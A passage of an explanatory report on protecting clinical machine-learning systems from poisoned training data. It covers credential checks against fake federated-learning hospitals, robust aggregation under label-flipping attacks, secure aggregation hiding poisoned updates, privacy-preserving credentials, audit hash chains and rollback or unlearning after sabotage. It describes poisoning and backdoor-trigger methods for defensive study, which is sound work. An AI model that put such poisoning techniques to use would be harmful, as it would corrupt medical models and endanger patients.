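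Tertulino and colleagues tested how a credential check affects the model itself. They used MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one hospital system, with 546,028 admissions, of which 2.16% ended in the patient's death. The model's task was to predict these deaths from seven facts, such as the patient's age, sex and number of diagnoses. The researchers deliberately divided the records unequally among ten simulated hospitals. In one of the random divisions, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest had 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

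Between two and 15 false hospitals took part from the tenth of 50 rounds, making up 17% to 60% of the participants. One kind all sent the same random numbers, and a second varied the numbers to look less alike. A third trained on real patients' records with the labels reversed, so that their updates were similar in size to honest ones.

The researchers measured the result by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5. With the credential check and no attack, the model scored 0.874 after 50 rounds. These are the average scores when the false hospitals reversed their labels:

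| Method | 5 false, 10 real | 10 false, 10 real |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum worked while false hospitals were a minority, but failed badly once they made up half the participants. Krum's score of 0.113 means that in about 89% of comparisons between a survivor and a patient who died, the model rated the survivor as higher risk. FoolsGold still worked in this test, but its score fell to 0.464 when just five false hospitals sent varied random numbers.

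Half is not an exact breaking point for every attack. Krum still scored 0.897 against ten false hospitals whose random numbers varied a lot, because none of their updates had close neighbours. An attacker who knew the operator used Krum could have made those updates more alike.

The credential check worked against all three kinds of attack, even when 15 of the 25 participants were false. This is unsurprising, since the system discarded the false hospitals' updates before averaging, so their contents couldn't affect the result. In effect, the experiment tested whether the software enforced the rule. The software rejected all 15,785 updates that false hospitals tried to register during training. It also failed to record three of 31,500 updates from real hospitals, which the researchers attributed to temporary faults.

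The training runs used a simple list of approved hospitals, which the issuer maintained. Tertulino and colleagues separately tested signed credentials with expiry dates. The system rejected forged credentials, expired ones and ones that belonged to somebody else on a private test system and two public test networks, though the researchers made only a few attempts of each kind.

### When a real hospital poisons the model

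An insider is an authorised contributor who supplies false data. Tertulino and colleagues tested the effect of an insider by having the largest of the ten real hospitals reverse its labels. With the credential check and plain averaging, the mean AUC over three runs fell to 0.746, but the runs varied widely, ending at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, the runs ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204.

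These hospitals did so much damage partly because they were large, and plain averaging gives larger hospitals more influence. In the random division described above, the largest one had 19% of all admissions.

Adding the median solved the problem in these tests. With the credential check followed by the median, the model scored 0.894 with one insider, 0.893 with two, and 0.893 when up to 15 false hospitals sent identical random numbers.

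The two defences work well together because the credential check stops an attacker from adding fake participants, and the median limits how much each real one can do. An attacker would then have to control about half of the real hospitals to defeat the median. But one or two insiders who reverse every label are an easy case for the median. Tertulino and colleagues did not test insiders who work together on a targeted attack, such as making the model miss deaths in one group, or who exaggerate how many records they have.

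The same reasoning applies to people. A hospital can accept corrections from a nurse with a valid credential only for the kinds of letters she handles, and ask a second person to confirm changes from urgent to routine. The credential may also deter her from sabotage, since she could lose her job and her registration. But it increases the risk if the operator stops checking her labels because of it.

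### What the check assumes and what it costs

Tertulino and colleagues prove that no update from a hospital without a valid credential can enter the model, provided that four assumptions hold:

1. The issuer is honest, and nobody has stolen its signing key.
2. Nobody can forge the signatures or the digital fingerprints that identify each update.
3. The shared record of approvals can't be altered, and it eventually includes every valid entry.
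4. The server that combines the updates follows the rules and uses exactly those that the system has admitted.

The first is the most doubtful in practice. An attacker now only has to deceive, bribe or hack the issuer, instead of inventing hospitals that can fool a statistical test. If that works, the issuer can approve ten false hospitals as easily as one, and the median will fail again.

Adding issuers makes the assumption harder to satisfy. Suppose an international project accepts credentials from 30 medical boards, and each has a 1% chance of approving an impostor in a given year. If the boards fail independently, the chance that at least one approves an impostor that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The project can reduce the damage by accepting each board's credentials only for hospitals in its own country.

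The proof also doesn't cover a dishonest server operator who admits only genuine updates and then publishes a different model. Ruling this out would require verifying the server's calculation, which Tertulino and colleagues leave for future work.

On a private test system, the check added about 1% to the running time. Each hospital trained for about five seconds per round and then took about 0.05 seconds to register its update. On a public test version of the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, confirmation typically took about 11 seconds, about twice as long as the training.

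Public ledgers also charge fees. At the prices the researchers assumed, one round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network, or about $2,800 for 100 rounds. A new fee schedule, already in use on the test network, would raise the cost per round to about $37. On a network that processes transactions separately and posts a summary to Ethereum, a round would cost about $0.14. These fees fluctuate, but they don't depend on model size, because the ledger stores only a short fingerprint of each update.

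A consortium may not need a ledger. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates, like those that secure websites, would exclude false hospitals just as well with negligible overhead. But a single operator would then enforce the rule and keep the records. A ledger lets every member check who joined and which updates the system admitted, which matters if the hospitals don't trust the operator. A hospital that collects corrections only from its own nurses gains little from a ledger.

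Hospitals that can't get a credential also lose the benefit of the shared model. In the simulation without an attack, the shared model averaged 0.868 on each hospital's own patients, compared with 0.850 for models the hospitals trained alone. In one division of the records, three hospitals with death rates below 1% gained between 0.05 and 0.08, while two with rates near 10% gained almost nothing. If hospitals that see few deaths also lack the staff to complete an application, the check would exclude those that benefit most.

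### How clinicians prove who they are

Clinicians already go through most of these checks on paper. Professional registers list who currently has a licence, and in many countries anyone can search them. A register gives an AI operator good evidence that a particular doctor is qualified, but it doesn't establish that the user is that doctor. An impostor can look up a real cardiologist and enter her name and registration number.

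A hospital checks a nurse's identity and registration when it hires her and then gives her an account. An outside AI service can rely on that account to identify her. *A Survey on Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Mazzocca, Acar and colleagues, 2024) calls this federated identity, in which one organisation confirms a user's identity to others. The AI service depends on the hospital to close the account when the nurse leaves.

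An AI service that admits verified clinicians from anywhere has no such employer to rely on. In the United States, it might ask for a National Provider Identifier, but a public directory lists these numbers, so knowing one proves little by itself. The service also needs to connect the number to the person, for example by checking an identity document or sending a message to an address at the hospital. It has to decide separately whether to learn from the people it admits. A licence may be a good reason to let a dermatologist ask questions about heart disease, but not to train the model on her ratings of the answers.

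The National Health Service in England came close to replacing these separate checks with verifiable credentials. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it built a digital staff passport so that staff could move quickly between hospitals. NHS England's procurement notice *Digital Staff Passports* confirms that the interim version used verifiable credentials. The supplier Condatis, which had an interest in presenting the project as a success, says in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Guest Blog* that the passport had been in use since summer 2020 and helped with the vaccination programme.

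A permanent version was supposed to follow. Its early design passed a government review on 13 October 2022, according to DHSC's *NHS Digital Staff Passport alpha reassessment*. The review described a service for doctors in postgraduate training and staff on temporary moves. Condatis planned a broader service, with credentials that would follow clinicians from graduation through registration and later training, and the blog gave August 2025 as the expected date for a full roll-out.

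The NHS instead retired the service on 5 December 2025, according to its *Digital Staff Passport* page. By then the passport could transfer the results of checks on identity, the right to work, criminal records and professional registration, which is most of what an AI operator would want to know about a clinician. An operator that had relied on it to authorise contributors would have had to find another issuer, though the closure isn't evidence that the cryptography failed.

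The NHS's *Identity Verification and Authentication Std for Health / Care* sets 31 December 2026 as the date for full conformance. Such a standard can make it more certain that an account belongs to a particular person, but the operator still has to decide what that person may teach the model.

Mazzocca and colleagues describe a broader scheme, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 to give citizens a secure way to identify themselves to online services across Europe. It became law in 2024 and gave member states until about the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that stores credentials. A doctor could use such a wallet to prove her identity to a hospital in another country. To prove that she is a cardiologist, she would need another credential from a body that knows her qualifications, and the hospital would have to accept that body as an issuer.

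### Lent, stolen and outdated credentials

Even a perfect issuer can't guarantee that the right person is using a credential. Nurses work in shifts on shared computers, and one may correct a letter while a colleague is still logged in, probably to save time. The system then records her correction under the colleague's name, adjusts the wrong person's trust score, and may accept a label that she has no permission to give.

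Mazzocca and colleagues note that many systems still rely on user names and passwords, which attackers can guess or trick people into revealing. People also reuse passwords, so one stolen from a website can open an account on another. A verifiable credential with a secret number is harder to steal, because a thief who copies the file still needs the number. It doesn't protect against someone who has the owner's unlocked phone or willing help.

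Neither the Napier team nor Tertulino and colleagues measured how often clinicians lend or lose their credentials. Their tests concern intruders who have no valid credential or who try to reuse one that is no longer valid, so a low failure rate isn't evidence that misuse would be rare on a hospital ward.

Tertulino and colleagues tested the reuse of outdated credentials. On a public ledger, anyone can copy a credential that a hospital has already used. Suppose an issuer approves a hospital in January with a credential that lasts until December, then revokes it in June. If the system checked only the signature and expiry date, someone could resubmit the January credential in July and restore the hospital's access.

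The researchers prevent this by storing the date of the latest credential or revocation for each hospital. The system accepts a credential only if

issue date > latest stored date, and expiry date > today

The January credential fails because it predates June. One issued in August would pass, so the issuer can readmit the hospital once the problem is resolved. In the test, the system rejected the old credential and accepted the new one.

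A contributor with a current credential can also have outdated knowledge. A doctor can be fully registered and still apply last year's threshold for urgent referral, and his credential would not reveal the mistake. The hospital could require training on the new guideline and have its training department issue a credential that expires when the guideline next changes. This would catch doctors who had missed the change, but not those who took the training and forgot it.

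When a credential is stolen, the date of the theft matters more than the date it is discovered. Suppose a thief uses a nurse's account to correct 20 letters a day and the hospital finds out after two weeks. Revoking her access prevents further corrections, but the thief has already submitted 280. The nurse may have corrected letters on the same days, so the hospital can't assume that everything under her name is false. It has to work out which corrections were hers and whether the system has already trained on the others.

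## Checking contributors without exposing them or their patients

To separate a thief's corrections from the nurse's own, the hospital has to reread the letters and find out who was at which computer. Most defences against bad data similarly require the contribution itself, to compare with other evidence, and the sender's identity, but protecting privacy means hiding both.

Patients and contributors have separate claims to privacy. A patient tells a doctor about a symptom in order to get treatment, and usually hasn't chosen to help train a model. Patients can lose their jobs over a leaked record, and those who expect leaks may stop telling doctors the truth. A contributor usually takes part knowingly and gains some influence over how the model treats other people, so an operator can reasonably ask more of contributors. But they may have good reasons for anonymity too. A junior doctor might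 not dare to correct her head of department's label if her name were attached, and a hospital could use trust scores to decide whom to promote.

An operator can often protect the patient's privacy but not the contributor's, or the reverse. For example, it can remove the patient's details from a referral letter and still record which nurse corrected it. It can also accept an anonymous rating of a chatbot's answer that repeats somebody's medical history.

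### What an update gives away

In basic federated learning the records stay at the hospital, but the server sees each hospital's update. *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing* (Soltan, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes using this method to train a screening test for COVID-19. Three NHS hospital groups, in Oxford, Birmingham and Portsmouth, removed identifying details from the records of 130,941 patients, and each group loaded its own records onto a small computer on site. In each of 150 rounds, the sites sent their new model parameters to a central server, which averaged them.

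The shared model reached an AUC of 0.872 on later patients in Oxford and 0.876 in Portsmouth, compared with 0.574 and 0.622 for models those sites trained alone. The researchers didn't need each patient's consent, because the data came from routine care and they could not identify anyone. Afterwards the sites destroyed the memory cards, which protects patients but also removes the exact data an investigator would want if one site's updates later looked wrong.

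A server that receives each contributor's update separately can compare the updates, but it may also learn something about the records used to produce them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a model with separate parameters for each word. Training changes some of these parameters only if the word occurs in the data. If the model were trained on referral letters, a hospital's update could reveal that one of its letters named a rare disease.

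### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of many contributors' updates but not the individual updates. In the simplest version, three hospitals have changes of 3, 5 and 4 to the same parameter and want the total. All sums wrap round at 100, like the hours on a clock, so 112 becomes 12 and −16 becomes 84.

1. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. A and B choose 62, A and C choose 17, and B and C choose 41.
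2. One hospital in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. Each hospital sends the result to the server.
4. The server adds up the results. Each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 62 + 17 | 82 |
| B | 5 | − 62 + 41 | 84 |
| C | 4 | − 17 − 41 | 46 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 212, which becomes 12 |

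The server can't work out C's update from the 46, because any update could have produced that number with different masks. But if A and B cooperate, they can subtract their own updates from the total, 12, to find C's.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks don't cancel, and the server gets 66 instead of 8. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have the participants give each other encrypted fragments of the secrets behind their masks. If enough participants remain, they can help the server remove C's masks. But C's message might only be late, and a server that had already removed the masks could then read C's update. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own, and the others release fragments for only one of that participant's two kinds of mask.

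The protocol still works if up to a third of the participants drop out. With about a thousand participants and a million parameters, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks.

### The masks also hide poison

If C sends 30 instead of 4, the server receives 72, which looks as random as 46 did. The total rises from 12 to 38, which might seem suspicious, but the server can't identify which hospital caused the rise. If C sends 6 instead, the total is 14 and probably nobody notices.

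Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all participants would follow the protocol honestly and studied only what the server could learn. Later versions add safeguards mostly against the server. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) simulates up to 70 hospitals that share a model for recordings of brain activity. Each hospital scales down its own update if it is too large, and a separate notary helps the hospitals check that the server added the updates correctly. A dishonest hospital could skip the scaling, and a correct sum can include a poisoned update. Rajabi and Toorani do not claim to protect against poisoning.

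The median, Krum and FoolsGold all compare individual updates, so the server can't apply them to masked ones. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes this conflict and mentions group testing as a compromise. With four hospitals, for example, the server could learn only the sums A + B, C + D, A + C and B + D, and test the model that each would produce. If A + B and A + C give bad models and the other two don't, A is probably the bad update. The server still can't calculate any single update from these sums. But a sum of two updates hides each one less well than a sum of all four, and the server needs a reference set on which the damage shows.

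Secure aggregation makes insiders harder to detect because the masks hide what each hospital sends. They don't hide who sent it, so the server can still check credentials and keep out fake hospitals as easily as it could without masks.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A hospital can prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing it. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, built a system that does this:

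1. The server sets a limit B, for example 1.5 times the median size that the participants report. A few participants who lie about their size can't move the median far.
2. Each participant puts every number in its update into a cryptographic commitment. This works like a sealed envelope that nobody else can read and whose contents the participant can't change.
3. The participant adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …) < B, where Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the numbers in the envelopes.
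4. The server rejects any update whose proof fails, and combines the rest so that it learns only their sum.

The limit stops the crudest attacks. In a test on handwritten digits with 30 participants per round, one participant could teach the model to read sevens as ones in a single round by multiplying its update by 30. A suitable limit prevented this.

The proofs were expensive. Lycklama and colleagues measured them with 48 participants and an image classifier of 273,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards:

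| Method | Time per round | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation without proofs | 21 seconds | 86% |
| Proof of total size | About 37 minutes (estimate) | 85% |
| Proof of total size, compressed update | 3.5 minutes | 82% |
| Limit on each number, checked at random | 2.2 minutes | 85% |

The last method is faster because the server checks only some of the numbers, which it chooses after the participant has sealed the envelopes. If at least 0.5% of all the numbers break the limit, a check of about 3,700 has a one in 100 million chance of missing every number that does. An attacker who changes only a handful of numbers could still go undetected.

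Proofs also increase the amount of data that participants send. For an update of 262,000 numbers, proving the update's total size increased the data sent from about 1 MB to 75 MB. Creating that proof took a fast computer 157 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a proof for a model with a billion parameters would take about a week per round.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a newer system that can remove cheating participants and still finish the sum. It needs three exchanges with the server, while the closest earlier system needs nine to 13. Each participant spends about 15 seconds on proofs for an update of about 16,000 numbers. The system is not designed for large language models, and a dishonest participant can still submit any false update within the limit.

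### What a small update can still do

Lycklama and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls one participant in every round and stays within the limit. Attacks on common images, such as ordinary sevens, succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attacks on rare images worked, but slowly. The model classified half of the European-style sevens as ones after 75 rounds, and in a second test it classified half of the pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks after 500. Honest participants had few such images, so their updates did little to correct the error.

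The researchers consider this attack unlikely in practice because they assume a system with hundreds of thousands of phones, where the server picks participants at random and an attacker seldom gets many turns. That reasoning applies less well to a group of hospitals. In the NHS study, the same three groups trained the model for 150 rounds, and each made up a third of the participants. In the digits test, attackers who controlled about 27% of the participants succeeded more than half the time, even with common images.

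Stronger proofs wouldn't necessarily detect false data. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), participants can prove that they carried out a training step correctly, but a hospital that trains correctly on false labels would also pass this test.

### Showing a licence without a name

A hospital can also learn less about the people it checks. The heart specialist's credential may contain her name, date of birth, registration number and speciality, but some systems only require proof that she is a licensed physician. Mazzocca and colleagues describe identity systems in which people keep their own credentials and decide how much to share.

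In one common design, the issuer signs a list of digital fingerprints, one for each of the specialist's attributes. It mixes a random number into each fingerprint so nobody can work out her date of birth by trying every date. The specialist sends the hospital the signed list, the words "licensed physician" and the random number used for that attribute. The hospital recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it is on the list. The other attributes stay hidden, but two systems that compare their lists could recognise her, because the list is the same each time. Other designs let her make a fresh proof for each use.

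If she were completely anonymous, the hospital couldn't keep a trust score for her or limit how much she contributes. A pseudonym can solve this:

pseudonym = H(secret number in her credential, name of the system)

H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The pseudonym stays the same within one system and differs between systems, like the code that prevents duplicate accounts on a website. Nobody can link two of her pseudonyms without her secret number. She also proves that the number comes from a valid credential, so she can't invent extra pseudonyms.

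Unlinkable pseudonyms also protect saboteurs. A hospital that catches a saboteur can't warn other hospitals, because it doesn't know which pseudonyms that person uses there. The issuer could keep the ability to reveal names under agreed conditions, but contributors would then have to trust the issuer not to misuse it.

### The only paediatric cardiologist in the region

Suppose a region has 4,000 doctors, of whom 60 are cardiologists and one is a paediatric cardiologist. If she discloses only that she is a licensed physician, she could be any of the 4,000, and if she discloses that she is a cardiologist, she could be any of the 60. But the system needs to verify that she can read children's heart traces. Once she discloses that she is a paediatric cardiologist, anyone who knows the region can identify her, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

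The stable pseudonym makes this worse, because anyone who traces one correction to her can trace them all. Hiding her speciality might not help either, because a doctor who keeps correcting labels on babies' heart traces is probably a paediatric cardiologist. Identifying her can also expose a patient. If she treats only one child with a certain defect, a neighbour may recognise the child from her name and the diagnosis.

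The issuer could certify a broader group, such as everyone trained to read children's heart traces. If 12 people in the region qualify, she is harder to identify, but the system can no longer give her more weight than the other 11. Leaving out the region would help if the system collects data nationally. Or her hospital could check her speciality and forward the correction without any details about her. The developer would have to rely on the hospital's check, and colleagues at the hospital would still know who she was. If none of these options is acceptable, the operator should tell her that it can't keep her anonymous and let her decide whether to contribute.

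### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Even if nobody sees the individual contributions, the finished model may reveal something about them. Differential privacy reduces this risk by making training partly random, typically by limiting each record's effect and adding noise. Training has this property, with strength ε, if changing one record never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε:

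P(outcome with the changed record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the change)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. An observer who sees the model then learns little about whether a particular record was in the data.

The same rule limits poisoning, as Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed. An attacker who changes k records can change them one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε. This gives the group bound:

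P(outcome after k changes) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome before)

The outcome might be a model that misses a certain cancer. With ε = 0.5, the limits are:

| Records changed (k) | Largest factor | If the chance was 1% | If the chance was one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65% | 1.65 in a million |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 7.4 in a million |
| 20 | 22,026 | No useful limit | 2.2% |

The protection is good against one false record but almost worthless against 20. These are upper limits on the damage, and an attacker may do much less. In experiments by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, attacks with enough poisoned records succeeded but did less damage than the theory allows.

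Many practical methods offer a weaker guarantee, which permits a small extra probability δ. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the group bound for this version, which adds

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

to the limit above. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this adds about 0.0001 for four records but 0.34 for 20. Twenty false records could then raise even a negligible chance to about one in three.

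The bound also depends on what counts as a record. If each letter is a record, a nurse who mislabels 20 letters gives k = 20. If everything one contributor supplies is a single record, k = 1, but the operator has to add more noise. One person with 20 accounts would still count as 20 contributors, so k would be 20.

The loss of accuracy depends on who adds the noise. A trusted hospital can estimate the share of urgent letters among 1,000 with ε = 0.5 by counting them and adding noise that typically shifts the result by about 0.3 percentage points. If the hospital isn't trusted with the labels, each of 1,000 nurses can randomly change her own label before sending it. To get the same ε, she has to report the wrong label 38% of the time, and the estimate is then typically off by about six percentage points. Lycklama and colleagues likewise warn that noise strong enough to hide each participant's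 update makes the model much less useful, and often impractical.

The noise affects counts of rare conditions most. For the trusted hospital, it amounts to about three letters, which hardly matters for a count of 200 but can hide a count of three. Differential privacy also limits the influence of true and false records equally, so it would prevent both a saboteur and the paediatric cardiologist from teaching the model something with a single letter.

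### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects both patients and contributors. Article 9 forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or scientific research under a law with suitable safeguards. A hospital that received a letter to treat a patient therefore can't assume it may also train a model on that letter. Researchers must use data that doesn't identify people if such data is enough for their purpose.

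A nurse's corrections and trust score are personal data about her, so she can ask to see them. The hospital may record who made a correction, but it needs a lawful reason, such as keeping its data secure, and may collect no more than necessary. These duties still apply if the hospital uses a pseudonym that it can link to her name. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymous data may not count as personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The data might therefore not count as personal for an AI company that receives only pseudonyms, though it probably would for a contributor whose role identifies her, such as the region's only paediatric cardiologist.

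In the United States, the HIPAA rules cover most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. They generally don't cover a chatbot company when patients describe their own symptoms to it. A hospital can share records outside these rules once it has de-identified them. To de-identify them, it can either have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small or remove 18 types of identifier, including names, exact dates and most places smaller than a state.

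That list covers patients and their relatives, employers and households, but not their doctors. A hospital could therefore leave the specialist's name on a correction, unless it knows that the remaining information could identify the patient. For research with identifiable records, the hospital usually needs the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board, but it can generally use its own records to improve its care without either.

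Staff can't be anonymous to their own hospital under HIPAA. Its security rules require the hospital to give everyone who uses electronic patient records a unique name or number, check that users are who they claim to be, and record activity in the system. The rules don't require the hospital to pass those names on to an AI developer.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, creates a common procedure for reusing clinical data in the EU. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. Article 53 allows reuse for training and testing algorithms, including AI systems. A developer needs a permit from a public body and must work inside a secure computing environment, taking out only non-personal data. Only people named in the permit may enter, each with their own user identity, and the environment logs their activity. Patients can opt out, with some exceptions.

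The regulation also forbids developers from re-identifying patients. A developer who finds a suspicious record therefore can't trace the patient to check the diagnosis, and would need help from the public body or the hospital that supplied the record. The hospital can compare the record with the patient's notes, but this won't reveal the tampering if the saboteur has changed the notes too.

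## Tracing and undoing bad contributions

A saboteur can change a patient's notes or a system's training data unnoticed only if the hospital keeps no reliable history of changes. Every check lets some bad contributions through, and the hospital can find and remove them later only if it recorded the right details when they arrived.

### What to record

The provenance of a piece of data is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. Take the thief who used a nurse's account to correct 20 letters a day for two weeks. To repair the damage, the hospital needs five facts about each correction:

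| What the system records | What the hospital can do with it |
|---|---|
| Contributor: the account, and the computer used | Separate the thief's corrections from the nurse's, if they used different computers |
| Time | Limit the search to the two weeks |
| Content: the letter, the old label and the new one | Ask someone to reread the letter and restore the right label |
| Authority at that time: the role and credential behind the account | Work out whether the rules allowed this correction on that day |
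| Model versions trained on it | Decide which versions to withdraw |

An account's current status doesn't show whether it was authorised when it made a contribution. If a hospital revokes a nurse's access and records only the revocation, the good corrections she made in January, when she still had access, will look unauthorised too.

Suppose the hospital retrains its classifier every Sunday night and the theft began on a Monday. The first retraining used 140 of the thief's corrections and produced version 41, and the second used all 280 and produced version 42, so version 40 is the last clean one. The damage may go beyond those 280 letters, because other nurses saw version 41's suggestions and may have accepted some wrong ones, which the system then counted as their labels. Recording which version's suggestion each contributor saw would help trace these labels. The hospital should also recalculate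 its trust scores, because disagreeing with the thief may have lowered colleagues' scores.

Barclay and colleagues propose storing a signed list of data sources, called a bill of materials, with the model itself. They borrow the idea from software companies, which list the components of a program so that they can quickly find every product that contains a faulty one. In their system, a web page shows practitioners what went into a model and whether any of its datasets have since been discredited. They also cite a South African case to show what can happen without such records. A privacy law passed in 2013 left people unsure whether the data behind some AI systems had been properly managed, and essential services stopped, including the distribution of medicines for chronic conditions.

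### An audit that doesn't trust the administrator

These records are of little use if someone can rewrite them, and the people who run the database are best placed to do so. *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop* (Kieseberg, Malle and colleagues, 2016) presents an audit designed to address this risk. In its setting, a doctor supplies data to a system that learns from it and gives treatment advice. After a harmful treatment, the doctor might alter the data that led to it. An honest doctor worries that someone will erase the system's bad advice and leave her with the blame.

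The design has four main parties:

- The doctor enters data about patients and treatments, and checks and corrects the system's results.
- The knowledge base is the database that stores all of this. The other parties communicate only through it.
- The "grid" is the set of programs that learn from the data and write their results back. Outside researchers supply it with medical data and new algorithms.
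- A trusted third party sets up the audit and later checks the database. It must be independent of everyone else.

The attacker may be the doctor, whoever supplies the programs' results, or an administrator. The database administrator can alter any record and control the logs. The file-system administrator can bypass the database and edit its files directly. The design is meant to withstand even an attacker with both sets of powers, as long as they don't fully control the server and its memory.

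Whenever someone changes the database, the software calculates a code called a witness and stores it with the change:

wᵢ = H(wᵢ₋₁ ‖ Dᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ rᵢ)

Here wᵢ₋₁ is the previous witness, Dᵢ the new record, tᵢ the time and rᵢ a secret random number. The sign ‖ joins these items end to end. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code that nobody can work backwards from. The third party chooses a secret starting value, and a generator calculates each random number from the one before, so the third party can reproduce the sequence later. The chain begins with w₀ = H(r₀).

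A toy version replaces H with arithmetic that can be done by hand. To get each new witness, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the record, the time and the secret number, and keep the last two digits. "Urgent" is 1, "routine" is 2, and the chain starts at 40.

| Record | Label | Hour | Secret number | Calculation | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent (1) | 9 | 58 | 7 × 40 + 1 + 9 + 58 = 348 | 48 |
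| 2 | Urgent (1) | 10 | 23 | 7 × 48 + 1 + 10 + 23 = 370 | 70 |
| 3 | Routine (2) | 11 | 71 | 7 × 70 + 2 + 11 + 71 = 574 | 74 |

That night the database administrator changes the second label to "routine". When the third party repeats the calculation, it gets 71 for the second record instead of 70, and 81 for the third instead of 74. The first mismatch is at the second record, so the tampering happened there.

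To hide the change, the administrator would have to replace the stored witnesses with 71 and 81. He can't calculate these without the secret numbers. If the formula left them out, he could simply recalculate every witness after the altered record, and the chain would look intact. (In the toy version he could work out the secret numbers from the old witnesses, which a real hash function prevents.)

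If several doctors share the database, the software adds the user's identity Mᵢ to the formula:

wᵢ = H(wᵢ₋₁ ‖ Dᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ Mᵢ ‖ rᵢ)

This is meant to stop any doctor or group of doctors from hiding a change, attributing it to a colleague or altering the order of events.

To check the database, the third party starts from an old backup that it trusts, repeats every logged change and verifies each witness. It then compares the result with the current database bit by bit, which exposes changes made directly in the files. A file-system administrator could still insert false data and remove it just before a check, so Kieseberg and colleagues recommend frequent checks at random times. This risk is more serious in a system that learns, because a model may have trained on the false data before it disappeared. The hospital could prevent this by checking the exact training data against the chain before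 each retraining.

Customers can't change how some commercial databases write their logs. For these databases, the third party keeps a live copy of the whole database, which means paying for a second system of similar capacity, its licences and the staff to run it.

An attacker with full control of the server could record the secret numbers and rebuild the chain. The third party may also be less independent than the design requires, for example if it belongs to the same hospital as the doctors and the database. Kieseberg and colleagues therefore recommend an outside body. They had not yet built a prototype to test in practice.

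The design also relies on the doctor entering true data. If the nurse had marked the second letter wrongly at ten o'clock, all three witnesses would still be valid. The chain can prove that a record is unchanged, but not that it was correct. It would preserve the mistaken nurse's labels on loss of vision, along with anything the saboteur entered under his own name. If an account were stolen, the chain would prove only which account made the correction, not who was using it.

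### Going back to an earlier version

The quickest remedy is to restore an earlier version, which the hospital can do within minutes if it has kept a copy of version 40. Suppose the hospital has collected 2,000 corrections since that version, including the thief's 280. Restoring it also removes the effect of the other 1,720, but the hospital can then train version 40 on those alone. The thief's corrections don't directly affect the retrained model, although someone should recheck any labels that came from accepting version 41's suggestions.

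Restoring an earlier version works only if the hospital has one from before the attack. If an insider has been active for two years, the last clean version may follow an outdated guideline, and the hospital would do better to retrain from scratch without his contributions. Retraining a small classifier may take one night, but a single training run for the largest models can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

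In federated learning, the server can't just subtract a bad hospital's updates, because the other hospitals' later updates started from a model that the bad ones had already changed. With secure aggregation, it doesn't have the individual updates either. The server has to return to a version of the model from before the first bad round and repeat the later rounds without that hospital. *FedUP* (2025), which tests a faster method of removing malicious participants, notes that removing an honest one by mistake can make the model worse.

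Retraining removes only the bad data that the operator has found. Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of a training set and found that leaving out 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model can learn the same hidden trigger from the remaining examples. This fits the earlier evidence that a fairly small number of poisoned examples can do harm. If a saboteur supplied 500 false records and the hospital finds 400, the new model is still trained on the other 100.

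### Splitting training by contributor

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to retrain with less computation. The operator divides the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models exchange nothing, and a majority vote among them decides each case. To remove a piece of data, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contains it.

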